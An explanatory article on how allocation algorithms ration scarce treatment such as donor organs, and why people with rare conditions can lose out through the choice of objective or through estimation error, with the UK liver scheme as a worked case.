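# How AI systems ration scarce treatment, and how to correct them when people with rare conditions lose out

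## What does it mean for an algorithm to ration treatment?

Rationing, in medicine, means deciding who gets a treatment that could help more people than there is supply for. Donor organs are the plainest case. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for one, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026), and surgeons there carried out just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. Intensive-care beds, hours of home care and very costly drugs run short too. Health systems hand part of the deciding to allocation algorithms. An allocation algorithm is a rule, from a simple formula to a learned model, that ranks or selects patients for a scarce treatment. (A learned model is one whose settings a computer has worked out from the records of past patients.)

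Suppose a donor dies in an American hospital and leaves a pair of healthy lungs. Several people on the waiting list could use them, because they have a compatible blood type and a chest of the right size. A computer scores and ranks these people, and the team treating the person at the top gets the first offer. Everyone ranked lower waits for a refusal or for another donor.

A committee made the comparison in advance, in general terms, when it decided what would raise a patient's score, and nobody compares those patients with one another on the night. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, distinguishes policies for hypothetical patients, such as the priority rules for a transplant list, from judgements about identified people, such as which of two emergency patients to scan first. An allocation algorithm joins the two by using a policy written for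 hypothetical patients to rank real ones, with no further discussion.

### From patient data to an offer

A hospital that accepts someone as a transplant candidate records their blood type, their medical urgency and its own location. When a donor becomes available, an organ procurement organisation, the body that recovers organs in its region, records the donor's details. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) runs the computer that matches the two. Its *How we match organs* describes how the software removes every candidate whose blood type, body size or other medical facts rule the organ out, and then ranks the rest. Each organ gets its own ranking, called a "match run".

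The algorithm makes predictions from patient data, then converts them into a score used to rank patients. For lungs, statistical models estimate how long each candidate can expect to survive over the next year without a transplant, and over five years with one. A formula called the Composite Allocation Score turns these estimates into points. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, shows that each estimate carried 25% of the available points until 2026. Another 25% went to children and to people who had donated an organ, 15% to candidates whose biology makes a matching donor hard to find, and 10% to "placement efficiency", which favours patients close to the donor.

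Those percentages are choices, and changing them can change who comes first even when no patient's health has changed. In November 2025 the board of the national transplant network voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink the other weights in proportion, after HRSA documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of the listed order. A public comment to HRSA dates the change to 7 May 2026. Suppose candidate A has 52 of the 90 points available for everything except efficiency, but lives far from the donor and earns only 2 of the 10 efficiency points. Candidate B has 45 and 8. Under the old weights, A leads by 54 to 53. Under the new ones, A's 52 points become 49.1 and her 2 become 3, while B's 45 become 42.5 and his 8 become 12, so B leads by 54.5 to 52.1. The real change also replaced the distance scale, which this example ignores.

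William Simmons, a Californian whose lung disease came from a rare genetic mutation, wrote to HRSA predicting that patients in his situation would die under the new weights. The agency's summary of expected effects covers travel, logistics and compliance, but it includes no estimate of deaths on the waiting list to compare with his prediction.

The patient at the top of the list gets an offer, which their own transplant team accepts or declines, according to UNOS's *Is it really a list?* If the team declines, there may be many more patients to try, since one donor's list can include thousands of candidates, according to LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025). In the UK, a liver team has 45 minutes to reply and may accept an offer for a named patient only for that patient, under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

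This last human step matters a good deal, because a high score helps a patient less at a hospital that often declines organs. About one in five donated organs goes unused. KSAT quotes Syed Ali Husain, a transplant researcher, on a study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between American centres in how quickly a kidney patient gets a transplant. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with organs from older donors or with unusual anatomy. Katherine Screws, the patient in KSAT's story, waited three years for an intestine, then received one within weeks at a new hospital.

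### What the ranking is meant to achieve

An algorithm's objective is the quantity that its designers set it to maximise, such as the total number of life-years gained. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the general problem as a sum. In a version with only one kind of treatment, each patient *i* has a number *uᵢ*, the expected gain in health from treating that patient compared with not treating them. A switch *πᵢ* equals 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. With *C* treatments available, the task is to

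maximise Σ *πᵢuᵢ*, subject to Σ *πᵢ* ≤ *C*.

When there is one organ, *C* is 1 and the solution is to treat the patient with the largest *uᵢ*. The total depends on how much health the treatments produce, not on who gets it.

Nobody can observe *uᵢ* directly, so a model has to estimate it. The quantity the model predicts, called its target variable, may differ from what the designers care about. Transplant doctors want their patients to live long lives, but the part of the American lung score that measures expected survival after surgery counts only the first five years. On that part, a patient who would live for twenty years gets no more points than one who would die in the sixth year.

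Rationing algorithms commonly predict who is in danger when they should predict whom the treatment would help. Ferzana simulated an emergency department with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. A risk-based policy gave places to patients whose predicted danger passed a threshold. A gain-based policy used equally accurate predictions but favoured patients for whom a place would reduce the danger most, with extra weight for severe illness. It produced 18–25% more measured health gain, and the difference grew as places became scarcer. The patients were synthetic, and the test somewhat favoured the gain-based policy because the outcome it measured was close to the one that policy was designed to improve. But the case for predicting benefit doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because a patient can be in great danger and still not be helped by a monitored bed.

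Transplant medicine has names for the quantities at issue. Need is how badly a patient fares untreated, utility is how well they fare treated, and benefit is the difference between the two. (What Ferzana calls utility is benefit in this vocabulary.) Consider three invented patients, all suitable for the same liver:

| Patient | Expected years without the liver | Expected years with it | Years gained |
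|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Ben | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Carla | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Ranking by need gives the liver to Ada, who would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to Ben, who would live longest after the transplant, though he could have lived for years without one. Ranking by benefit gives it to Carla. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, similarly tells patients that the three goals "would each pick a different person".

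Under a need-based rule, fewer people die waiting, but the organ may go to someone who does not live long with it. A utility-based rule maximizes the years patients live after surgery with each organ, but leaves the sickest at greater risk of dying on the list. A benefit-based rule is a compromise between the two. The Trust calls it the hardest of the three to check because it depends on two predictions, one of which is about a future that won't happen. Most national schemes rank by need, though the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by predicted benefit since 2018.

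Who gets the liver also depends on the unit of measurement. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for its quality. Suppose Carla has a second illness, so that her years score 0.5 without the transplant and 0.6 with it, while Ben's score 0.6 and 0.9. Ben now gains 6.9 QALYs (13 × 0.9 minus 8 × 0.6), Carla gains 5 (10 × 0.6 minus 2 × 0.5), and Ada can gain at most 4. The liver goes to Ben instead of Carla because she has a second illness that the transplant would not treat.

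All of these calculations depend on predicting how a patient will fare, which is harder when the condition is rare. US law defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and EU law as one that affects no more than five in every 10,000. For an allocation algorithm, the number of records matters more than the legal threshold, so a rare condition here means a disease, or an unusual form of even a common disease, with too few patients for ordinary statistics to describe well. The gap in scale can be large. In 2025 American surgeons transplanted more than 27,000 kidneys and 88 intestines, by KSAT's count.

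### Where allocation algorithms work now

Organ matching is the most developed use of rationing algorithms, and in the United States the rules differ by organ. Liver candidates are ranked by MELD 3.0, the current version of a score that estimates how soon a patient will die without a transplant, and the most urgent candidates within a certain distance of the donor hospital are generally matched first, according to HRSA's *Current policy & guidance*. The kidney rules also count time spent waiting. Heart candidates are sorted into six levels of urgency, which depend partly on the treatment a patient is receiving.

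Researchers have proposed replacing those six levels with a risk score based on five laboratory values and four devices that support the patient. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that when the researchers re-ran the lists for 45,530 donor hearts, 15.7% of the candidates ranked first by the new score died within six weeks if they got no transplant, compared with 11.2% of those ranked first under the present system. Two-thirds of the people who had received a heart ranked lower under the new score. If the aim is to give hearts to those who need them most, the present levels often put the wrong person first, though the study cannot show whether that should be the aim.

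According to Segal, emergency departments usually treat urgent cases first and then everyone else in order of arrival. Intensive care units also need a rule for when ventilators run out. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for testing ventilator rules by simulation, which is about the only safe way to compare them. The law also limits such rules, since several European countries forbid doctors to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients in order to save others with a better prognosis (*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, 2025).

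Some hospitals and insurers also use predictions to choose which patients get extra care, such as a nurse who coordinates treatment for someone with several illnesses. In *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech*, Becker describes the best-known failure, an algorithm that underestimated the care needs of Black patients and overestimated those of white patients, which made Black patients less likely to get the extra care.

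Insurance approval and surgical waiting lists are less clear-cut examples of rationing. An insurer's software may flag a request for an expensive drug for refusal, but the scarce resource is money, and no other patient is waiting for that particular dose. A waiting list for hip operations does have a next patient, but that patient usually gets the operation eventually, so the algorithm is rationing time. For someone whose condition is getting worse, the length of the wait can determine whether the operation still helps.

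### Formulas, learned models and language models

Most systems that set patients' priority for treatment are fixed formulas. Anyone with the published weights and a patient's data can calculate the score by hand. The formula may include estimates that statisticians derived from past patients, as the lung score does, but those estimates don't change until a committee revises them.

Models that find their own patterns in large sets of records remain mostly in research or pilot use in transplantation, according to *Beyond generic principles* (Primc, 2026). They tend to predict survival better than the established scores, but the more complex ones make it harder to explain why one patient ranked above another. Primc argues that this matters more in allocation than at the bedside. A patient can consent to an opaque prediction that helps their own doctor assess an offer, but people who lose a place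 in the queue because of one have not consented to it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are newer still, and their proposed uses in transplantation are mainly paperwork, communication with patients and help with research. *Who deserves a transplant?* (Euronews, 2026) reported that, when asked to choose between kidney patients, they make different choices from doctors.

A system's technology does not determine whether it decides or advises. A match run decides, in the sense that matters to patients, because its output fixes who gets the first offer and the clinicians who receive the offer do not re-sort the list. Other tools inform a person, who then chooses. UNOS's *Predictive analytics* describes one that appears on the screen when a kidney offer arrives and estimates how long the patient might wait for another offer and how likely they are to survive the next three years without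 a transplant. In a 2022 pilot at 15 transplant programmes, the share of offers that teams accepted on the mobile system rose from 16.8% to 19.7%. The rise was modest, but every acceptance takes a kidney away from the next person on the list, so advice to one team also affects patients whom that team does not treat.

Any of these systems can produce a bad pattern of results, such as repeatedly putting people with a rare condition last. Those in charge can accept the pattern, arguing that the algorithm is getting the most health out of the available supply. They can also limit the algorithm's choices with a rule, such as a minimum share for the group. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes another such rule, which forbids passing over patients close to death for small or uncertain gains. Or they can halt the algorithm and use a fallback while it is off,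 perhaps an older formula or doctors' judgement.

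## Why can maximising outcomes leave out people with rare conditions?

An algorithm that maximises total health can pass over a group of patients for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is its objective. Even if the algorithm's estimates are right, the group gets less when treating other people adds more to the total. The second is error, where the algorithm underestimates how much the group needs treatment or would benefit from it.

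### When the estimates are right

Suppose a hospital has 100 treatment slots and 200 patients who want one. 180 of the patients have a common disease and would each gain 5 life-years from treatment. The other 20 have a rare disease and would each gain 4. If the hospital maximises total life-years gained, and every estimate is correct, all 100 slots go to people with the common disease, for a total of 500 life-years. Giving one of those slots to a patient with the rare disease would lower the total by a year, so no one with the rare disease is treated.

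The rare patients would gain 80% as much as the others but receive nothing, because treatment goes first to whoever would gain most, however small the difference. They would still receive nothing if they gained 4.9 years, or only 1, but at 5.1 years all 20 would be first in line. The number of slots also matters, since the rare patients get none unless there are more than 180.

Real patients with the same disease differ from one another, so the result is less extreme in practice. Suppose the gains in each group follow a bell curve with the same average as before and a standard deviation of one year. The best allocation then treats about 54% of patients with the common disease and 18% of those with the rare one. If the number of slots falls from 100 to 20 and nobody's health changes, those shares drop to 11% and just over 1%. Patients with the common disease go from being three times as likely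 to be treated as patients with the rare one to more than eight times as likely.

People with rare conditions are likely to lose out fairly often under this objective, even though it doesn't penalise rarity itself. A rare genetic disease may damage several organs, while a transplant replaces only one, and doctors have had fewer patients to learn from in improving the treatment.

Cost is another reason. To get the most health from a limited budget, a system ranks patients by gain per dollar, much as Ferzana's simulated policy picked patients by gain per unit of resource. Suppose the budget is $5 million. Treating the common disease costs $50,000 and gains 5 years, or $10,000 per life-year. A drug for the rare disease costs $300,000 and gains 10 years, or $30,000 per life-year. The whole budget goes to 100 people with the common disease, although each patient with the rare disease would gain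 twice as much as any of them. Treating one patient with the rare disease would gain 10 years, but it would mean turning away six people with the common disease, who would lose 30 years in total. Drugs for rare diseases tend to be expensive because the manufacturer must recover its development costs from few patients, so a group can be ranked last because it is small, even when its treatment works very well.

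### Estimates pulled towards the average

Now suppose the patients with the rare disease in the 100-slot example would really gain 6 years each, with everything else unchanged. The best allocation then treats all 20 of them and 80 of the others, for 120 + 400 = 520 life-years. Whether the algorithm finds that allocation depends on how it estimates the gain, and the hospital has records of only five earlier patients with the disease.

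Five records are a poor guide, since one patient who died in surgery, or one who lived for another thirty years, would swing the average. Statisticians therefore blend a small group's own average with the average across all diseases, and give the group's own data more weight as records accumulate. They call this shrinkage. A typical formula for a group with *n* records is

estimate = *w* × (group's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (overall average), where *w* = *n*/(*n* + 20).

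In the standard derivation, the 20 is the variance among patients with the same disease divided by the variance among the diseases' true averages. If the overall average is 4 years and the five recorded patients did gain 6 on average, then *w* is 5/25, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 years. The common disease has thousands of records, so its estimate stays at 5. The hospital therefore gives all 100 slots to patients with the common disease, who gain a total of 500 life-years instead of the 520 that were possible.

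| Records of the rare disease | Weight on its own data | Estimated gain (true gain: 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | No rare patient gets a slot |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Tie |
| 80 | 0.8 | 5.6 | All 20 rare patients get a slot |

Because there are only five records, those patients would have had to gain more than nine years on average to lift the estimate above 5. Patients who never get a slot also add no records of how well the treatment works, so the group cannot build up evidence in its favour.

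Shrinkage is still a sensible method. Across many small groups, it produces smaller errors than using only each group's few records. It sometimes favours people with a rare disease. For example, if the true gain were 2 years, the same formula would give 3.6. It harms people with a rare disease for which the treatment works unusually well. Learned models often do something similar without an explicit formula, because engineers train them with a penalty for fitting a few cases too closely.

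Hospitals label diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). More than half of the codes in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, have no direct ICD equivalent, according to *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a test of language models on rare diseases in hospital notes. A patient with one of those diseases is recorded under a broader code, if at all, so the estimate of their outcome is based on other patients with that code.

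A group with sparse records can miss out on treatment even when a model's estimates for it are right on average. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study what happens when a model can tell patients apart better in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 people have a common disease and 100 have a rare one, and one in ten of each group would benefit from a specialist appointment. For the common disease, the model identifies 100 people with a 70% chance of benefiting and gives the other 900 about a 3% chance. It lacks the data to tell the rare-disease patients apart, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. If 100 appointments go to the people with the highest estimated chances, people with the common disease get all of them, and the ten people with the rare disease who would have benefited miss out.

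Each of those percentages is correct as a frequency, which statisticians call calibration within groups. But the scores of patients with rare conditions are all in the middle, so a tight cut-off that admits only the top scores excludes them. In a simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon, with a cut-off at the top 1% of the population, a large majority of those admitted came from the group with the more widely spread predictions.

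### Predicting the wrong quantity

More records don't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. The best-documented case is the American algorithm that underestimated the care needs of Black patients. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names Optum as its maker. Black patients are not a small group, but the same error can affect people with rare conditions.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, and data on later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. Software automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

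The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients' care $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination, which reduce the care people receive. Excluding race from the algorithm's inputs did not stop it from underestimating Black patients' health needs.

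To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and examined the patients whom each one placed in the top 3%:

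| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and also captured more illness. The hospital lost some ability to find expensive patients, but that matters only if saving money is part of the aim.

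Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. However, the study measured need and relied on the hospital's assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most from the programme, so it doesn't show how much health anyone lost.

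Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same data to study what a developer should do if cost is the only available target. They trained one model on all 150 inputs and another on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but including it here made the ranking reflect illness less closely, so the larger model chose patients less well even though its extra information was accurate.

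Other vendors' models may not have the same problem. In 2020, Milliman tested two of the risk models it sells, using the Obermeyer study's definition of racial bias, and reported no indication of it. This is some evidence, though it is not independent.

A model trained to predict cost could underestimate or overestimate how ill people with rare conditions are. Someone whose disease has no treatment, or who has not yet been diagnosed, may be very ill but cost little, and the model would score that person as healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that delays in diagnosis average four to eight years. Someone on a very expensive drug would get a high score, even if the drug has made their condition stable. Obermeyer and colleagues did not divide patients by the rarity of their diseases, so we can't tell from their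 figures which effect is larger.

Severity scores can fail in a related way, because they measure the usual signs of a disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the UK's previous liver score, which used the blood levels of a few markers. Those markers show how badly the liver's chemical functions are failing. In polycystic liver disease, an inherited condition, cysts can enlarge the liver until the patient struggles to eat or move, while blood tests stay close to normal. A score based on blood tests would rate that patient as only mildly ill, even if the records included many similar patients.

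A model can also underestimate patients' risk because they have received good care. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent people with asthma to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. A model could underestimate the risk to people with rare diseases under close specialist care for the same reason.

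### Accuracy figures that hide small groups

Developers usually report one accuracy figure for all patients. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a model can be wrong about every one of them and still be 99% accurate.

More sophisticated measures can also hide the problem. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that detect 30 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a system gives a higher score to an image with a finding than to an image without it. The organisers preferred average precision, which falls when false alarms outrank true cases. The runner-up's AUROC was 0.92 out of 1, but its average precision was 0.74 for common findings, 0.46 for rare ones and 0.33 for very rare ones. AUROC can be high even when a system detects rare findings poorly, because images without a rare finding are so numerous that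 the system can rank nearly all of them correctly and still place many false alarms above the few true cases.

The winning system was an exception, scoring 0.83 on very rare findings. Scores like this are weak evidence, because on one such finding the winner scored a perfect 1.0 and the runner-up 0.01, which suggests there were very few test images.

Language models show a similar gap in diagnosis. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients and checked whether each model's first guess was the right disease. Most of the eight small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, were right about 40% of the time on diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000, but none exceeded 4.6% on rarer ones. The best language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 49.5% on the more common diseases and 22.4% on the rarer ones.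 The small models' stated confidence was also far too high on the rarest diseases, so a doctor could not rely on it to warn of a wrong diagnosis.

Much of the gap may come from how language models learn, rather than from very rare diseases being harder to recognise. A much simpler program, which matches a patient's findings against published disease profiles, scored 31.4% on the less rare diseases and fell only to 25.6% on the rarest. This comparison is uncertain because some profiles draw on the same reports as the test cases. Under a stricter control, the program's 25.6% could fall as low as 5.2%.

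Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found that language models ranked the correct rare disease first in 43.3% of cases, but accuracy varied widely. It was 52.0% on a test set in which 29% of the diseases were ultra-rare (affecting fewer than one person in a million), and 21.7% on one in which 53% were. One specially trained model scored 47.6% on diseases that were in its training data and 7.0% on diseases that were not. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The reviewers rated every result at high risk of bias, chiefly because the test cases might have been in the models' training data.

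The choice of test cases can reverse whether a model appears better at diagnosing rare or common diseases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested ten models on radiology cases. On published teaching cases, nine of the ten did better on rare diseases than on common ones. On routine cases from a Chinese hospital, seven of the ten did better on common diseases when given only the patient's written history. Teaching collections favour striking examples of rare diseases, and models may have trained on those examples. A developer who tests only on such cases could therefore conclude that a model is especially good at diagnosing rare diseases.

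An allocation algorithm needs a diagnosis, so a misdiagnosed patient gets an outcome estimate for a disease they don't have. Models that forecast illness from hospital records are also less accurate for less common diseases. *Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models* compared several of these models on two large American databases, and all of them did substantially better on the most frequent fifth of diseases than on the rest.

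### How an auditor can tell the two kinds apart

An auditor can check whether, among patients with the same score, one group turns out to be sicker, or to gain more, than the others. Obermeyer and colleagues used this test. If patients with rare conditions have an estimated gain of 4.4 years but go on to gain 6, their disadvantage comes from error in the estimates. If their estimated gain is 4 years and they gain 4, the estimates are right and the disadvantage comes from the objective. The test has to use the outcome that the designers care about, because the American algorithm would have passed a test based on cost.

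The auditor can then rerun the allocation with corrected estimates. If patients with the rare condition really gain 6 years, they get 20 slots and the total gain rises from 500 to 520 years. If they really gain 4, the allocation stays the same. Both kinds of disadvantage can occur together. If the true gain is 4.6 years and the estimate is 4.2, the algorithm underestimates how much these patients benefit, but correcting the estimate still leaves them behind patients with a common disease, who gain 5.

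A calibrated model can pass the first test and still leave a group out, as in the example of the specialist appointments, so the auditor should also compare how widely predictions vary within each group. Moving appointments from people with a 70% chance of benefiting to people with a 10% chance would lower the expected total benefit today. A medical test that identified which patients with rare conditions would benefit could raise that total, so the remedy in this case is better information.

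Whether something counts as an error depends on the stated aim. The five-year limit in the UK's liver score is an error if the designers want to maximise patients' whole lifetimes, but it is part of the objective if they want to maximise survival to five years. An auditor therefore needs the aim in writing before looking at the results.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of patients. An auditor has to estimate benefit by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and small groups give imprecise estimates. Suppose individual gains have a standard deviation of four years. With five patients, the average gain has a margin of error of about five years in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish a gain of four years from a gain of six. Narrowing the margin to one year would take about 60 patients.

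Formally guaranteeing a system's accuracy takes far more patients. Jiang and colleagues calculate that it would take about 26,600 patients with diseases in their rarest group to certify 80% accuracy for a system that answers only the 10% of cases where it is most confident. The collection of published cases they used has 4,780.

Better methods can somewhat reduce the number of records an audit needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a technique that used 1,024 records to identify the less biased target in the care-management data, though few rare diseases have even that many. Auditors can also pool records across hospitals, ask specialists to review individual cases, or test the model on two invented patients who differ only in their diagnosis. If the cause is still unclear, the auditor should record it as unknown. Finding no error in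 five records is very weak evidence that the estimates are right.

The distinction matters because total health and the group's share conflict only when the objective itself causes the disadvantage. Correcting an error in the estimates takes slots from 20 people with the common disease, who may well object, and collecting the data costs money, but the total rises by 20 life-years. In the original example, where patients with the rare condition gain 4 years each, giving them ten of the 100 slots lowers the total from 500 life-years to 490. Better estimates can't recover those ten life-years, so anyone who wants to move the slots has to argue that a fairer division is worth the loss.

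## What happened when the UK ranked liver patients by predicted benefit?

The UK's scheme for allocating donated livers has disadvantaged patients in both ways. Patients with liver cancer lost out because of an error in the estimates, and young adults lose out largely because the score's objective counts only five years of a patient's life. The scheme also reserves some livers for people with unusual conditions, whom its main score does not rank.

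*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) explains that before 2018 a liver went first to the transplant centre whose zone the donor had died in, and the centre chose a patient according to need. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to compare ways of choosing among adults on the waiting list. The group was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. Counting from the operation would have left out everyone who died waiting. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

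The case for ranking patients by predicted benefit rested on a simulation. Statisticians used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using a separate set of patients whose records had not gone into either model, they worked out who would have received each liver under three rules. These ranked patients by need (predicted survival without a transplant), utility (predicted survival with one), or benefit (the difference between the two). The benefit rule gave the best results for deaths on the list and total years of life. Such a simulation has to estimate what would have happened to patients whose simulated treatment differs from what they really received, so a fault in the models can also distort the test.

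### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the organisation expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The scheme covers livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. The most urgent patients get the first offers, followed by some children and people who need several organs. Most of the remaining livers go to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped are outside the scheme and go to a nearby transplant centre, whose doctors choose the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, and they accounted for about a quarter of UK liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

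When a liver becomes available, the computer considers patients with a compatible blood group who weigh within 20 kg of the donor. For each of them it runs the two models. The first predicts the patient's chance of still being alive after one day, two days and so on for five years, assuming no transplant. The second predicts the same chances if the patient receives this particular liver. Adding up the daily chances gives the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive on day *t* without a transplant and *S*₂(*t*) the chance with one, then

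TBS = Σ *S*₂(*t*) − Σ *S*₁(*t*), with both sums running over the 1,826 days of the five years.

A patient who can expect to live 1,600 of those days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. The first number measures utility and the second reflects need, because the fewer days a patient would live without the liver, the higher the score.

The 2018 version used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as Attia, Rowe and colleagues note in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). The facts about the patient include age, the cause of the disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function and, for people with cancer, the number and size of tumours. Those about the donor include age, diabetes and cause of death. Because the donor's details affect the second model, a patient's score varies from liver to liver.

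The policy in force since October 2025 lists only 16 patient factors and six donor factors. One patient factor, whether the patient is in hospital, has had zero weight in the models for patients without cancer since NHS Blood and Transplant changed it in May 2023. Transplant centres have to keep sending in new test results because the computer calculates each score from the latest set, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025).

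### Did fewer people die waiting?

In the scheme's first two years, NHS Blood and Transplant used the score to offer 68% of the livers from brain-death donors. Allen and colleagues, some of whom designed and run the scheme, report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly compared with the years before. Survival measured from when patients joined the list improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

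NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* contains a longer run of figures, covering the period to September 2025. The table shows what happened to adults on the ordinary ("elective") list, grouped by the year they joined. Each year starts on 20 March, and the death figures include people whom doctors removed from the list because they had become too ill.

| Year of joining | Transplant within one year | Died or too ill within one year | Died or too ill within two years |
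|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| *Scheme begins, March 2018* | | | |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year only) |

Deaths fell sharply among patients who joined the waiting list in the first year of the scheme. But more of those patients also got a transplant, so a better supply of livers could partly explain the fall. Since the pandemic, only about 60% of patients have had a transplant within a year, fewer than before the scheme. That would normally mean more deaths, yet the share who died or became too ill for one in that time has stayed at 8% or 9%. The scheme is therefore probably sending livers to people who would otherwise have died soon.

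Most of this advantage had disappeared by the end of the second year, when 11% to 13% of the recent patients had died or become too ill, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. The scheme may only delay some of the deaths it prevents in the first year, because about a quarter of patients are now still waiting when that year ends.

Even the first-year improvement may have had little to do with the benefit calculation. In 2018, the UK changed both how it ranked patients and whether they competed for livers locally or nationally. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by sending more livers to regions with many very ill patients, and that the new score may simply measure need better than the old one. Comparing results from before and after 2018 cannot separate these explanations.

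### Why a tumour lowered a patient's score

Hepatocellular carcinoma, the main cancer that starts in the liver, usually develops in a liver that long-term disease has already damaged. If two patients have equally damaged livers and one also has a tumour, that patient would probably die sooner without a transplant. To check whether the score reflected this, Attia and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, calculated their scores, then added a cancer and changed nothing else.

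Having cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the score's model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant than patients who didn't have cancer. By the researchers' measure, a small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival and a large one raised it by about half. National reports on the scheme's first three years showed that the score rarely directed livers to people with cancer. Patients with cancer were also 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to die on the list or become too ill for surgery (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

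The error probably came from how the statisticians built the score. They used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each fitted to separate data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Doctors often list someone for a transplant because of a tumour while the liver still works fairly well, and a model fitted to such patients will predict good survival. That prediction can be far too optimistic for someone with both a tumour and a failing liver. Each set of models can look reasonable on its own, so the fault becomes visible only when someone runs the same patient through both.

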